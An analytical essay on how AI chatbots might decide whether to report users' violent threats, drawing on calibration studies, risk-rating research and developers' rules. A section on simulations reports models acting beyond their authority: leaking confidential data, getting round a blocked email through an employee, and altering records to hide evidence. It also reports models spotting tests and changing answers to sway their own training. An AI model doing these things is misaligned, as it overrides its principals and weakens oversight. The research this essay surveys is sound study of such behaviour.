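The sentence "I'm going to shoot him on Sunday" could come from a man who has bought a gun or from a novelist working on dialogue. Diab notes that people use chatbots to write crime novels, play out video-game scenes and vent about their lives. A divorce lawyer who hears the sentence in person can be fairly sure it isn't dialogue for a novel, but a chatbot gets both kinds of user through the same chat window.

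Role-play is harder still, because the model writes half of it. A user's threat may be one character's reply to a threat the model has just written for another. Jokes depend on tone and on what the listener already knows about the speaker, and text conveys neither well.

Some threats made to an AI system are tests. For *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025), four licensed therapists wrote statements, including 12 threats to harm other people, to test six chatbots. They chose statements that any therapist would treat as very high risk in a real session. A provider that saw only the prompts would have seen what looked like a very dangerous user, although nobody was in danger. Researchers, journalists and curious teenagers all run similar tests, and the better tests more closely resemble real threats.

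A user may also accuse someone else. Suppose a woman writes that her former husband told her he will kill their son. She may be right, she may have misunderstood him, or she may be lying to get armed police sent to his home. Her lawyer would know about any custody dispute and might have met the husband. If an AI company passes her account to the police, they may give it more weight than it deserves because it comes from a company rather than from a former wife with a grievance.

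People who do mean harm can exploit the same ambiguity, for example by presenting a planned shooting as the plot of a novel. A provider would be easy to fool if it ignored everything users called fiction, but it would report novelists if it gave the label no weight.

### How well models' probabilities match outcomes

Researchers often score probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

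ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and admitting it would have scored 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. So some models can judge their own reliability about as well as a person can, at least on questions about arithmetic, famous books and where a marble ends up.

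Predicting events is a different skill. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a betting site, that had already been settled, with no other information. On questions settled after mid-2025, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. That is only slightly better than the 0.216 a forecaster would have scored by ignoring the questions and always giving the overall frequency of "yes". Three of the four scores may overstate the models' forecasting ability, because those models' training data apparently ran past mid-2025 and could have included some of the answers. Of the two smaller Qwen models, one did no better than that forecaster and the other did worse.

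AI systems that can gather evidence do far better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes several whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

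Access to evidence probably explains much of the gap between these systems and the ones Li and colleagues tested, though they differ in other ways too. A chatbot lacks that access when a user threatens someone. It can search for news about an election, but it can't find out from the news whether this user owns a gun.

Even perfect calibration would not be enough to show an AI system which users to report. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Similarly, a model that gave every user a one in a million chance of attacking somebody might be exactly right on average, but it would not distinguish dangerous users from the rest.

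Brier scores also hide errors about very rare events. Suppose one user in a million will attack, and a model assigns every user a 1 per cent chance. Its Brier score is about 0.0001, very close to the perfect score of 0, but among a billion users it predicts ten million attackers instead of a thousand.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models attach higher numbers to probability words than people do. If a user writes that he will "probably" hurt someone, the model may therefore think he is surer than he is. But if the provider's rule covers "likely" violence, the model may require a higher probability than the rule's drafters intended.

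### Ratings of suicide risk and violence

Most of the research comparing models with clinicians concerns suicide. For *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) collected 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people in crisis. Kim, a psychiatrist, graded each on four levels, from no sign of personal risk up to an attempt or immediate danger. The researchers compared his grades with those from OpenAI's moderation tool, which providers use to catch content that breaks their rules, and from general-purpose models given his written instructions.

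The best of these models, Claude Haiku 4.5, chose the same level as Kim for 59 per cent of the posts and came within one level for 89 per cent. The better version of the moderation tool matched him on 49 per cent. It typically erred by choosing the top level, where it put 69 of the 123 posts that Kim had rated one level below and 21 of the 54 he had rated two levels below. If it had been used to trigger emergency calls, it would have produced many false alarms.

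Kim wrote the levels, the instructions and the grades, so Claude's advantage partly reflects how well it followed one psychiatrist's reasoning. No one found out what happened to the people who wrote the posts. Clinicians' predictions of violence are often wrong, so a model whose predictions matched theirs perfectly would be wrong just as often.

According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of earlier studies, chatbots' judgments matched clinicians' fairly well when the risk was very low or very high, but not in between. These intermediate cases are also where a reviewer would most want help, since few people need software to recognise a clear sign of risk such as a suicide note.

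There is less evidence on violence between people. Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, turned 180 people's accounts of past experiences into short case descriptions and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet assess them. Fifty concerned violence by a partner. The models' severity ratings agreed substantially with the participants' own, and the models did better on partner violence than on suicide. But these participants were describing violence they had already experienced. A model that can assess such an account may still be unable to predict from an angry man's messages whether he will hit his wife.

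### Whether a model can tell when

If a user says he will carry out a threat on Friday, a model can easily identify the stated date, though the user may be lying or may change his mind. The timing is harder to judge when he gives no date.

One study in the review separated acute risk, meaning danger in the near future, from chronic risk, which lasts for years. Compared with mental health professionals, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute ones. Their treatment plans followed the chronic ratings but not the acute ones, and GPT-4o recommended hospital for every patient. If the rule for breaking a confidence depends on how soon harm is likely, a chatbot that makes errors like these would miss urgent cases and raise false alarms about less urgent ones. These models are old, and current ones may do better.

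Krishnan and colleagues told a somewhat newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for urgent language and references to time. The share of posts it graded correctly rose from 51.4 to 51.6 per cent. Even a correct top grade would not have shown that an attempt was imminent, because the top level also covers past attempts.

An AI system also can't tell why a user has stopped writing. The user may have calmed down, moved to another chatbot or left the house with a weapon, and the system can't telephone to find out, as a therapist can when a patient misses an appointment.

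### Unsupported claims

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested how much models discount information they have only because someone said it. Each model read a short description of an everyday scene and estimated the probability of a statement about it. In separate runs, the prompt added new information, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The table gives the average change in the estimate, in percentage points, for three recent models.

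| New information | gpt-6.1-sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting fact | +25.9 | +25.4 | +27.9 |
| Supporting hearsay | +23.3 | +24.0 | +24.9 |
| Contrary fact | −24.7 | −18.6 | −28.7 |
| Contrary hearsay | −16.5 | −13.9 | −23.5 |

In these models, an anonymous claim supporting the statement had about 90% of the effect of a fact. An anonymous claim against the statement lost more of its effect, up to a third. If the same were true of threats, "someone said he's planning to kill her" would raise a model's estimate of the danger nearly as much as firm knowledge of the plan, while "someone said he was joking" would do less to lower it.

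That is far from certain. The scenes came from photograph captions, nobody in them had a motive to lie, and there was no correct answer for how far an estimate should move. Jhang looked at the two directions separately only after seeing the results, and an older open model, OLMo-2, showed the opposite pattern. Still, a model that barely distinguishes hearsay from fact in harmless scenes is a poor safeguard against a false accusation.

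The form of the question also mattered. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the share of gpt-6.1-sol's answers at 5 per cent or below, or at 95 or above, fell from 25 to 14 per cent. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it fell from 30 to 4 per cent. Slovic and Monahan had seen clinicians' estimates shift with the answer sheet in much the same way. A provider that sets a numerical threshold would therefore have to specify the exact question too.

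### Models shown apparent wrongdoing

Some experiments have gone beyond ratings and given models ways to contact outsiders. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with fabricated evidence of misconduct. Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh* reported that in some conditions the model tried to alert regulators, the police or the press, although the tests gave it wider permissions than ordinary users do. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* quotes Anthropic's warning that such reporting could misfire when a model had "incomplete or misleading information".

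Results depend on what counts as reporting. Willison, who blogs about AI, described an informal test from the same year that counted messages to government agencies or the media as reporting, but not internal complaints or warnings to the user.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used a similarly strict definition. The researchers cast each model as an assistant at a fictional AI company that was about to publish a safety claim. The model found an older test result suggesting that the claim was false, and managers told it to drop the matter. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models and counted the runs in which the model itself tried to send confidential information outside the company. Claude Opus 4.7 did so three times, six other models did so once each and the remaining six never did, for a total of nine out of 260 runs.

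The count leaves out a less direct route. In one run the researchers describe, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors and found the address blocked. It then gave the evidence to a frightened junior employee and helped her word a question, which she posted to researchers at other companies.

The same model can react to the same facts in opposite ways. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000 that investors didn't know about. He told the model that the line recording the payment was left over from a planning exercise, which the model could not verify. In 13 of 20 runs it altered company records in ways that could hide evidence. In another run it warned the company's lawyer and the investors without telling him. Lynch and colleagues think it should have refused to help any further, partly because a model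 that exposes a user may be wrong about his guilt.

In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau and Fung (2026) found that silence was the more common failure. They gave 16 models a scenario involving fraud and violent crime. Most suppressed evidence to protect the company's profits, though some firmly resisted.

Models sometimes detect that a scenario is artificial. In a third scenario from Lynch and colleagues, about an experiment at an AI company, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test. Models from companies other than Google did so in at most two. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Lynch and colleagues cite work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness raised its blackmail rate in an older scenario from zero to about 7 per cent. Low rates of misbehaviour in simulations may therefore understate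 how often models would misbehave outside them. A model may also mistake a real threat for a test, and may then have no reason to flag it.

Telling a model the consequences of its judgment can change the judgment. Lynch and colleagues had models read transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction, and asked whether that AI had complied. The correct answer was always no. When the prompt warned that a "no" would help train future models out of such refusals, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly answered yes 74 per cent of the time. When the prompt attached that consequence to a "yes" instead, the model answered yes 3 per cent of the time. With a stricter definition of compliance, it answered correctly 92 per cent of the time even under the original warning.

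Models from other companies made far fewer of these errors, but the researchers had picked refusals that Claude models tend to approve of. A provider faces the awkward possibility that a model will rate a threat differently if it has been told that a high rating sends police to the user's home.

### A thousand planners among a billion users

Even a very accurate detector has trouble with rare events. The figures below are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose a provider has a billion users and one in a million is planning an attack. Its detector catches 99 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Human reviewers then keep 90 per cent of the true flags and 1 per cent of the false ones.

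| | Planning an attack | Not planning one |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged by the detector | 990 | about 1,000,000 |
| Kept by reviewers | 891 | about 10,000 |

Only about one flag in a thousand is real. After review, roughly 10,900 cases remain, of which 891 are real. If the provider reported all of them, more than nine in ten reports would be false alarms, and it would still miss 109 planners.

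Before any flag or review, the odds that a given user is a planner are one to a million. A flag multiplies those odds by 990 (99 per cent divided by 0.1 per cent), and surviving review multiplies them by another 90. Together that is a factor of about 89,000, which raises the odds to only about 1 to 11, so the user is still probably not a planner.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If one user in 100,000 is a planner, 47 per cent of the remaining cases are real. If instead reviewers keep 10 per cent of the false flags rather than 1 per cent, fewer than 1 per cent of the remaining cases are real. The second change is quite plausible, because reviewers see the same text that the software flagged, and a novel extract that it flagged wrongly may mislead them too.

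Detecting suicide risk is a different problem because the signs are much more common. Krishnan and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of more than 1.2 million users a week whose conversations explicitly indicate suicidal planning or intent. Even if there are a billion users, that rate is over a thousand times the one assumed here for attacks. If the same detector were used to find these conversations, more than half of its flags would be correct before anyone reviewed them. A detector that works tolerably for suicide could therefore be useless for mass violence, even if it is equally accurate for both.

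Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, warns that if knowing about a threat creates a legal duty to report it, a company may monitor less to avoid learning of threats.

### What questions, records and reviewers add

An AI system can ask. Mecca, the lawyer in *McClure v. Thompson*, never asked his client the obvious question, but a chatbot can ask it within seconds. Suppose that 30 per cent of the real planners left after review would give an answer that confirmed the danger, and 1 per cent of the others would. About 73 per cent of those who confirmed it would be real planners. Among those who didn't, the share of real planners would fall only from 8 to 6 per cent. An admission is therefore strong evidence, but a denial is weak evidence because a planner will deny it too. The wording also matters, because asking "Is this for a story?" gives a planner an excuse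 that asking "What's been happening with him?" doesn't.

Chatbots have often failed to ask about a user's suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), an AI judge assessed chatbots' replies in simulated conversations. Half of its 90 ratings on whether a chatbot had confirmed the user's risk were "High Potential for Harm", because the chatbot had not found out whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd (2025) found that a version of OLMo-2 became less likely to invite further conversation as the signs of suicide risk increased. Under either kind of trigger, this cuts off information when the provider needs it.

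Asking the user questions takes little time while they are still there, but the answers add to a record that the police may later read. Therapists explain at the outset when they would break a confidence. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a psychiatry journal, cites reports that Character AI's and Meta's chatbots had told users their chats were confidential when they weren't. Users who believe this may answer frankly and regret it, while those who have heard that their chats aren't confidential may lie or leave.

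Patterns over time can distinguish users whose messages look alike on a single evening. A user's claim to be writing fiction is much more believable if he has already shared three hundred pages of the same thriller. A user who has raged about his boss every Friday for a year without harming him is probably not about to start. It is more worrying if a user moves from rage to asking about the boss's route home.

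To see such patterns, the provider has to keep and scan everyone's conversations, including those of the many people who will never threaten anybody. Patterns also take weeks to form, and by then the last chance to prevent the harm may have passed. They can't include what the user does offline or under another account. Detecting a pattern also doesn't help unless someone acts on it. According to a lawsuit that Lior describes, Google flagged a man's account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it, and he later killed himself.

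Human reviewers bring common sense and some training. Lior proposes a narrow duty to warn that would arise only after a person has reviewed a flag. This would keep unreviewed flags away from the police, but strangers would read private conversations. In the illustrative example, they would read the chats of about a million innocent users to find 891 planners. At five minutes per user, that would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for some 40 full-time reviewers. If the provider employed fewer, flags would wait longer for review.

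Diab considers a variant in which companies would report to an independent body with trained threat assessors, as Canadian banks report suspicious payments to a government agency. The assessors would probably judge better than company staff, but Diab objects that they would still see only fragments of language and not know the user's circumstances. To find out whether the user owns a gun or has attacked someone before, they would usually have to give the police a name, which is itself a disclosure.

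## How do the candidate triggers perform on the same cases?

A lawyer who decides that a harm is certain enough can call the police, but an AI model usually may not, because its developer has told it to leave that decision to people. A trigger for AI systems could therefore govern a human reviewer's decision to call the police, or a milder step that the model takes itself.

### What developers let the model do

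Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how their models should behave, and train the models to follow it. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) tell Anthropic's model, Claude, to more or less rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, meaning reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission from the people it works for. They accept that such a report could in principle be right if the misconduct were severe and Claude had tried everything else. But they think Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI. They admit that the rule can make Claude behave worse than an exemplary human professional would.

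Claude can still object in the conversation, suggest another course, ask for authority to do more, or decline to take part. Someone with the authority can also give it a reporting channel. For example, a hospital could let Claude send suspected dosing errors to its safety officer. When a life is at risk, Claude should point the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the business running the product has told it to stick to other subjects. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* web page says the constitution covers the company's general-access models, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

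OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids a model to adopt goals of its own, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality" (for example, through whistleblowing or vigilantism), evading shutdown, and raising revenue for OpenAI. The model may consider the company's aim of benefiting humanity when it interprets an instruction, but it must not act on that aim directly unless somebody tells it to.

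Another rule in the same document requires the model to "proactively try to prevent imminent real-world harm". In one example, a user is frightened because a stranger is hanging around outside the house at night and won't leave. The model should tell the user to call emergency services. If it says it is contacting the police itself, OpenAI marks the reply as "Overstepping". The user has no secret to protect and might welcome the call, so OpenAI objects to the model acting on its own, not to a breach of confidence. The rule about preventing harm does not override the ban on enforcement. Both have the highest rank, and when two such rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

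None of this limits what the provider may do. In a note beside the ban, OpenAI says it uses automated monitoring to look for violations and may refer cases to the police after human review. The note covers "an imminent threat of serious physical harm or other severe public safety risks", which has the same ambiguity as the lawyers' rule. If "imminent threat" applies only to the physical harm, the company could refer a slow poisoning of a town's water even if the danger was not yet imminent.

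On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged, so the ban on enforcement has probably survived. Under the new edition, the model should flag evidence that an AI is misaligned or that human oversight has failed, and should not get round a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. The second rule would forbid what Claude Opus 4.5 did in one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, when its email to the auditors was blocked and it helped a junior employee spread the evidence instead.

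### Five triggers and six cases

To compare the triggers on the same action, suppose that someone who has only the text of a conversation must decide whether to alert the police or a regulator, and that the authorities would act on a true warning. The cut-offs below are arbitrary, but a trigger needs one to produce a definite answer. In the first four triggers, "harm" means death or serious injury.

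- *Imminent harm only*: if the words are meant seriously, the harm will come within a week.
- *Reasonably certain harm only*: the chance of harm is at least 90 per cent, at any date.
- *Either one*, as in the lawyers' Comment [6]: harm is at least 90 per cent likely within a week, or there is a present and substantial threat of later harm. "Substantial" means at least 25 per cent here, and "later" means any time from now on.
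- *Both together*: harm is at least 90 per cent likely and will come within a week.
- *Observable signs*: the text contains at least two of a named target, means in hand and steps already taken.

The six cases are invented. The chance in each is what a careful reader might estimate from the text alone, and the last column gives the truth, which that reader doesn't know.

| Case | What the text contains | Chance of harm | When | The truth |
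|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | A chapter in which a man who has bought a rifle and timed the guards attacks a real railway station this Friday | 0.01% | Days | Fiction |
| Poisoning | "Tom in accounts will be poisoned tonight", and nothing else | 30% | Hours | A workmate plans it, and the user overheard him |
| Waste | A plant manager who has begun dumping solvent near village wells asks for a timetable, and attaches laboratory reports | 95% | Years | People will fall ill |
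| Fixation | Months of violent fantasies and praise for past killers, with no target or date | 5% | Unknown | The user will attack in seven months |
| Accusation | A claim, with screenshots, that a named neighbour has a rifle and a plan of a school, and will attack on Thursday | 50% | Days | The user forged the screenshots |
| Company files | An AI agent preparing a filing for a drug pump finds 14 failures in the test log but two in the report | 30% | Months | The test rig was faulty, and engineers repeated the tests |

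Applying each trigger gives these results.

| Case | Imminent only | Reasonably certain only | Either one | Both | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | False alarm | Correct | Correct | Correct | False alarm |
| Poisoning | Correct | Missed harm | Correct | Missed harm | Missed harm |
| Waste | Missed harm | Correct | Correct | Missed harm | Correct |
| Fixation | Missed harm | Missed harm | Missed harm | Missed harm | Missed harm |
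| Accusation | False alarm | Correct | False alarm | Correct | False alarm |
| Company files | Correct | Correct | False alarm | Correct | Correct |

"Reasonably certain only" gets the most cases right, four of the six, but this count is a poor way to choose a trigger because the cases are not equally common. If ten thousand people write violent scenes for every one who overhears a poisoner, a trigger that reports novelists is far worse than one error in six suggests. Requiring both conditions gets three cases right only because it never permits disclosure and three of the cases happen to be harmless.

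### Where the triggers fail

The poisoning is the most urgent case, and three of the five triggers miss it. The message is too short for anyone to be 90 per cent sure, and it has only one of the three signs, a named target. A reader can't even tell whether the user is the poisoner, a witness or someone joking about the canteen food.

Comment [6] covers the poisoning only because "later" is read here to include tonight. Read literally, the comment leaves a gap between its two limbs. A developer who copied it word for word into a model's instructions could get a system that reports a possible poisoning next month but not the same poisoning tonight. A human lawyer would probably recognize this result as unintended, and a capable model might too, but rewriting the sentence would be safer.

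In the waste case, a trigger that requires imminence fails because the illness comes years after the exposure. The list of signs does better because the manager has the solvent and has already begun dumping it. If he had asked about the timetable before the first discharge, only one sign on the list would have been present, and the list would have missed the harm when a warning would have done the most good.

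The novelist's case creates the opposite problem. A well-written attack scene has a target, a weapon and preparations because readers want them, so a list of such details will flag good thrillers more often than bad ones. Counting only the user's own weapons and preparations would fix this case, but a planner could then avoid being flagged by writing "he" instead of "I". A request for something the story doesn't need would be better evidence. A novelist can invent the guards' shifts, so there is some ground for concern if a user insists on the real ones for this Friday.

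No trigger on the list catches the fixated user. Lowering the probability cut-off to 5 per cent would catch him, but it would also cause about 19 false alarms for each attacker, if that estimate is right. Adding "fixation" to the list of signs would still leave him one sign short, and treating fixation as enough by itself would cause a similar number of false alarms. The better hope is that the evidence will change over seven months. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation or across several. If the user later names a school and mentions that he has bought a gun, the list of signs would catch him, provided he is still using the same account.

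The forged accusation wrongly triggers disclosure under the list of signs, since a liar can supply all three. It also meets the comment's low threshold, and better forgeries could meet the 90 per cent threshold. "Reasonably certain" gives the correct answer only if the reader stays at 50 per cent despite detailed but unchecked claims. There is reason to doubt that a model would, because in Jhang's experiments hearsay that supported a statement moved models' estimates nearly as much as fact did.

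The list could count only what an AI system observes directly. An agent connected to a user's email might see the receipt for a rifle, which is harder to fake than a sentence about one. Under this rule, the system would ignore users' accusations against other people, including true ones. This does less harm than it seems to, because a user who makes a true accusation can usually call the police without help. The person who forged the screenshots can call them too, but would have to make the false report personally and might be prosecuted for it. If the AI system passes on the story instead, the liar gets a report made without taking that risk.

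In the company files case, a low threshold could lead an agent with partial access to report a company that has done nothing wrong. The agent has two documents that disagree, but not the engineer's note explaining why. A 30 per cent chance that patients will be hurt counts as a substantial threat under the comment, so the agent may report the company to the regulator, even though a single question to the engineers would have explained the discrepancy.

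### Matching the evidence to the action

In several of these cases the trigger goes wrong because the only options are staying silent and telling the authorities. The break-even formula, C/(C + B), gives a different threshold for each action. In the table, C is the harm done by a needless step and B is the harm averted by a useful one, on a scale where preventing a death for certain counts as 100. Asking a question has a B of 10, on the guess that it alone would avert one real harm in ten. All the values are guesses except the police figures, which come from the earlier example of a lawyer reporting a client.

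| Action | C | B | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give emergency information | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Ask a question | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |
| Alert a human reviewer | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Refuse help | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| Contact the police | 50 | 100 | 33% |

A model needs very little evidence to give emergency information, because a user who doesn't need a telephone number can ignore it, though repeating it constantly still has some downside. In OpenAI's example, a model watching a user cook by video should say nothing when the user walks away from a lit stove, but should speak when black smoke rises from the pan. This timing trigger for a very mild action works because there is still time to take the pan off the heat after the smoke appears. When the video shows someone working under unstable scaffolding, the model should warn at once, since there may be no safe moment to do so later. Both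 answers fit a trigger based on the last chance to prevent harm better than one based on whether harm is "imminent".

Asking a question has almost as little downside, and the answer can change the probability. Suppose the model asks how the user knows that Tom will be poisoned, and the user describes a workmate with a bottle of antifreeze. If such an answer is ten times as common when the danger is real as when it isn't, the chance of harm rises from 30 to about 81 per cent, well above the break-even probability for the police. The model should give the emergency number in the same message, because Tom could be poisoned before the user answers.

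OpenAI bars its model from asking about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. For example, if somebody asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, the model should do the arithmetic without asking whether they mean to build one. The restriction makes sense for refusals, since a person planning to build a bomb would say no. It still allows the model to ask a user who mentions a poisoning what has happened and whether Tom is safe.

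Refusing a request breaks no confidence, and how much evidence a refusal needs depends mainly on what the user wants. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best reply to all of them. They would have it refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million could misuse the answer, and grant others even if most senders meant harm, because the answer could do little damage. Editing the novelist's prose is close to harmless, while explaining which poison would go unnoticed in Tom's soup is much more dangerous.

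Stated intent alone can also be enough for a refusal. OpenAI tells the model to refuse the same calculation if the person asking about the spherical bomb adds that they want to buy explosives for it. Refusing prevents very little, because anyone can look up the formula for a sphere. OpenAI reasons that helping would amount to endorsing the plan, so likelihood and timing hardly matter. The model should refuse the plant manager's request for a dumping timetable for the same reason, though the harm is years away.

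An alert to a human reviewer is less of a breach of confidence than a report to outsiders, because the provider already holds the text. But a person who believed that only software would read it may still feel betrayed when a stranger does. An alert from the model could give the reviewer more information than providers' existing automated flags, because the model can ask the person a question first and pass on the answer. At a break-even probability of 2 per cent, the fixated user qualifies for an alert and the novelist does not.

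Whether the fixated user also qualifies for a police report depends on how many victims the attack would have. With one victim, his 5 per cent probability of attacking is far below the break-even probability of 33 per cent. With eight, B rises to 800 and the break-even probability falls to about 6 per cent. The estimates are too rough to distinguish that from 5 per cent, so a reviewer would do better to look for more evidence than to argue over the difference.

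For the accusation, the right step is to give the user the number to call. The user can contact the police, so a report from the AI system adds little. If that reduces B from 100 to 5, the break-even probability rises from 33 to 91 per cent, and the accusation's 50 per cent no longer supports a police report, as it seems to in the table.

The pump could injure many patients, so the arithmetic might justify telling the regulator at a probability of 30 per cent or even less. The agent should still ask the engineers first, because the pump won't reach patients for months and the agent loses almost nothing by asking. If the engineers can't explain the missing failures, the agent can refuse to prepare the filing and use whatever reporting channel the company has given it.

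### The case for barring outside contact

If a model could contact the police, anyone able to write a convincing story could use it against someone else. The person who forged the neighbour's messages would need only to persuade a chatbot, and could keep rewording the story until the chatbot made the call. Strangers could deceive an agent in the same way through the web pages and company files it reads. OpenAI already warns of attackers who plant instructions on an internal web page, and they could plant false evidence there just as easily. OpenAI also tells its models not to reinterpret their rules because a user claims that thousands will die otherwise.

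Copies of a model also make the same mistakes. Askell and colleagues point out that every copy of a Claude model has the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so consistent errors add up. A lawyer who mistakes a joke for a threat makes one needless call to the police, but a model that misreads a bomb plot in a popular role-playing game might make fifty thousand in an evening, and the police might miss a real warning among them.

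A model's high confidence in a particular case does not settle the matter either. Suppose that in one year a provider's models are 95 per cent confident that a threat is real in each of a thousand conversations, but forgers, pranksters and researchers are behind 700 of them. Only 30 per cent of the threats are real, which is below the break-even probability for a police report, even though the model's estimate in each conversation is far above it. A bar on contact could then do less harm than a strict probability trigger. These figures are invented, but people who want to fool a model have reason to make their stories convincing, so its most confident judgments may include many of its worst mistakes.

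The ban also does less harm when a provider has human reviewers. The user may still be referred, but a person has to take responsibility for the referral.

### The case against

Reviewers may be too slow to stop a poisoning planned for tonight. The model can urge a user who is a witness to call the police, but that advice is useless if the user is the poisoner. In that case, a model that can't reach anyone quickly could do little except try to talk him out of it. This is a good argument for staffing a queue of urgent alerts day and night, which a company that made over 200 referrals in three months could afford. It is a weaker argument for letting the model telephone the police.

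Some conversations have no reviewer because anyone can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has released the weights, on a private computer where no provider sees the text. Lifting the ban would help very little in those cases, since the computer's owner also decides whether the model can send a message.

The case of the company files is harder for defenders of the ban. Suppose the failures were real and the head of the company ordered the false report. An internal channel would take the agent's concern to the person who caused it, and a company that falsifies data has little reason to set up a better one. A human engineer in that position might go to the regulator. The agent could refuse to prepare the filing, but somebody else could finish it.

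Agents working inside other companies could alert their provider, but few businesses would buy a product that sent their confidential files to its maker. A law could instead require a company that uses AI agents for safety filings to name an outside auditor whom the agents may contact. The agent's report would then be authorised and so comply with Anthropic's rule, and the auditor could ask for the engineer's note before involving a regulator.

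The ban also leaves the final decision with a provider that has its own interests. Referrals can drive away customers and bring bad publicity, and British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's leaders overruled reviewers who wanted to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge user. Letting the model decide would remove that obstacle, but the provider could train the model to stay silent. An independent body that audits the provider's decisions would be a more direct remedy.

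Anthropic's reasons for the ban could weaken if models become better at judging evidence or if police forces set up desks for reports from AI systems. OpenAI's reason, that a model should not pursue goals nobody gave it, would apply even to a model that was always right about who was dangerous.
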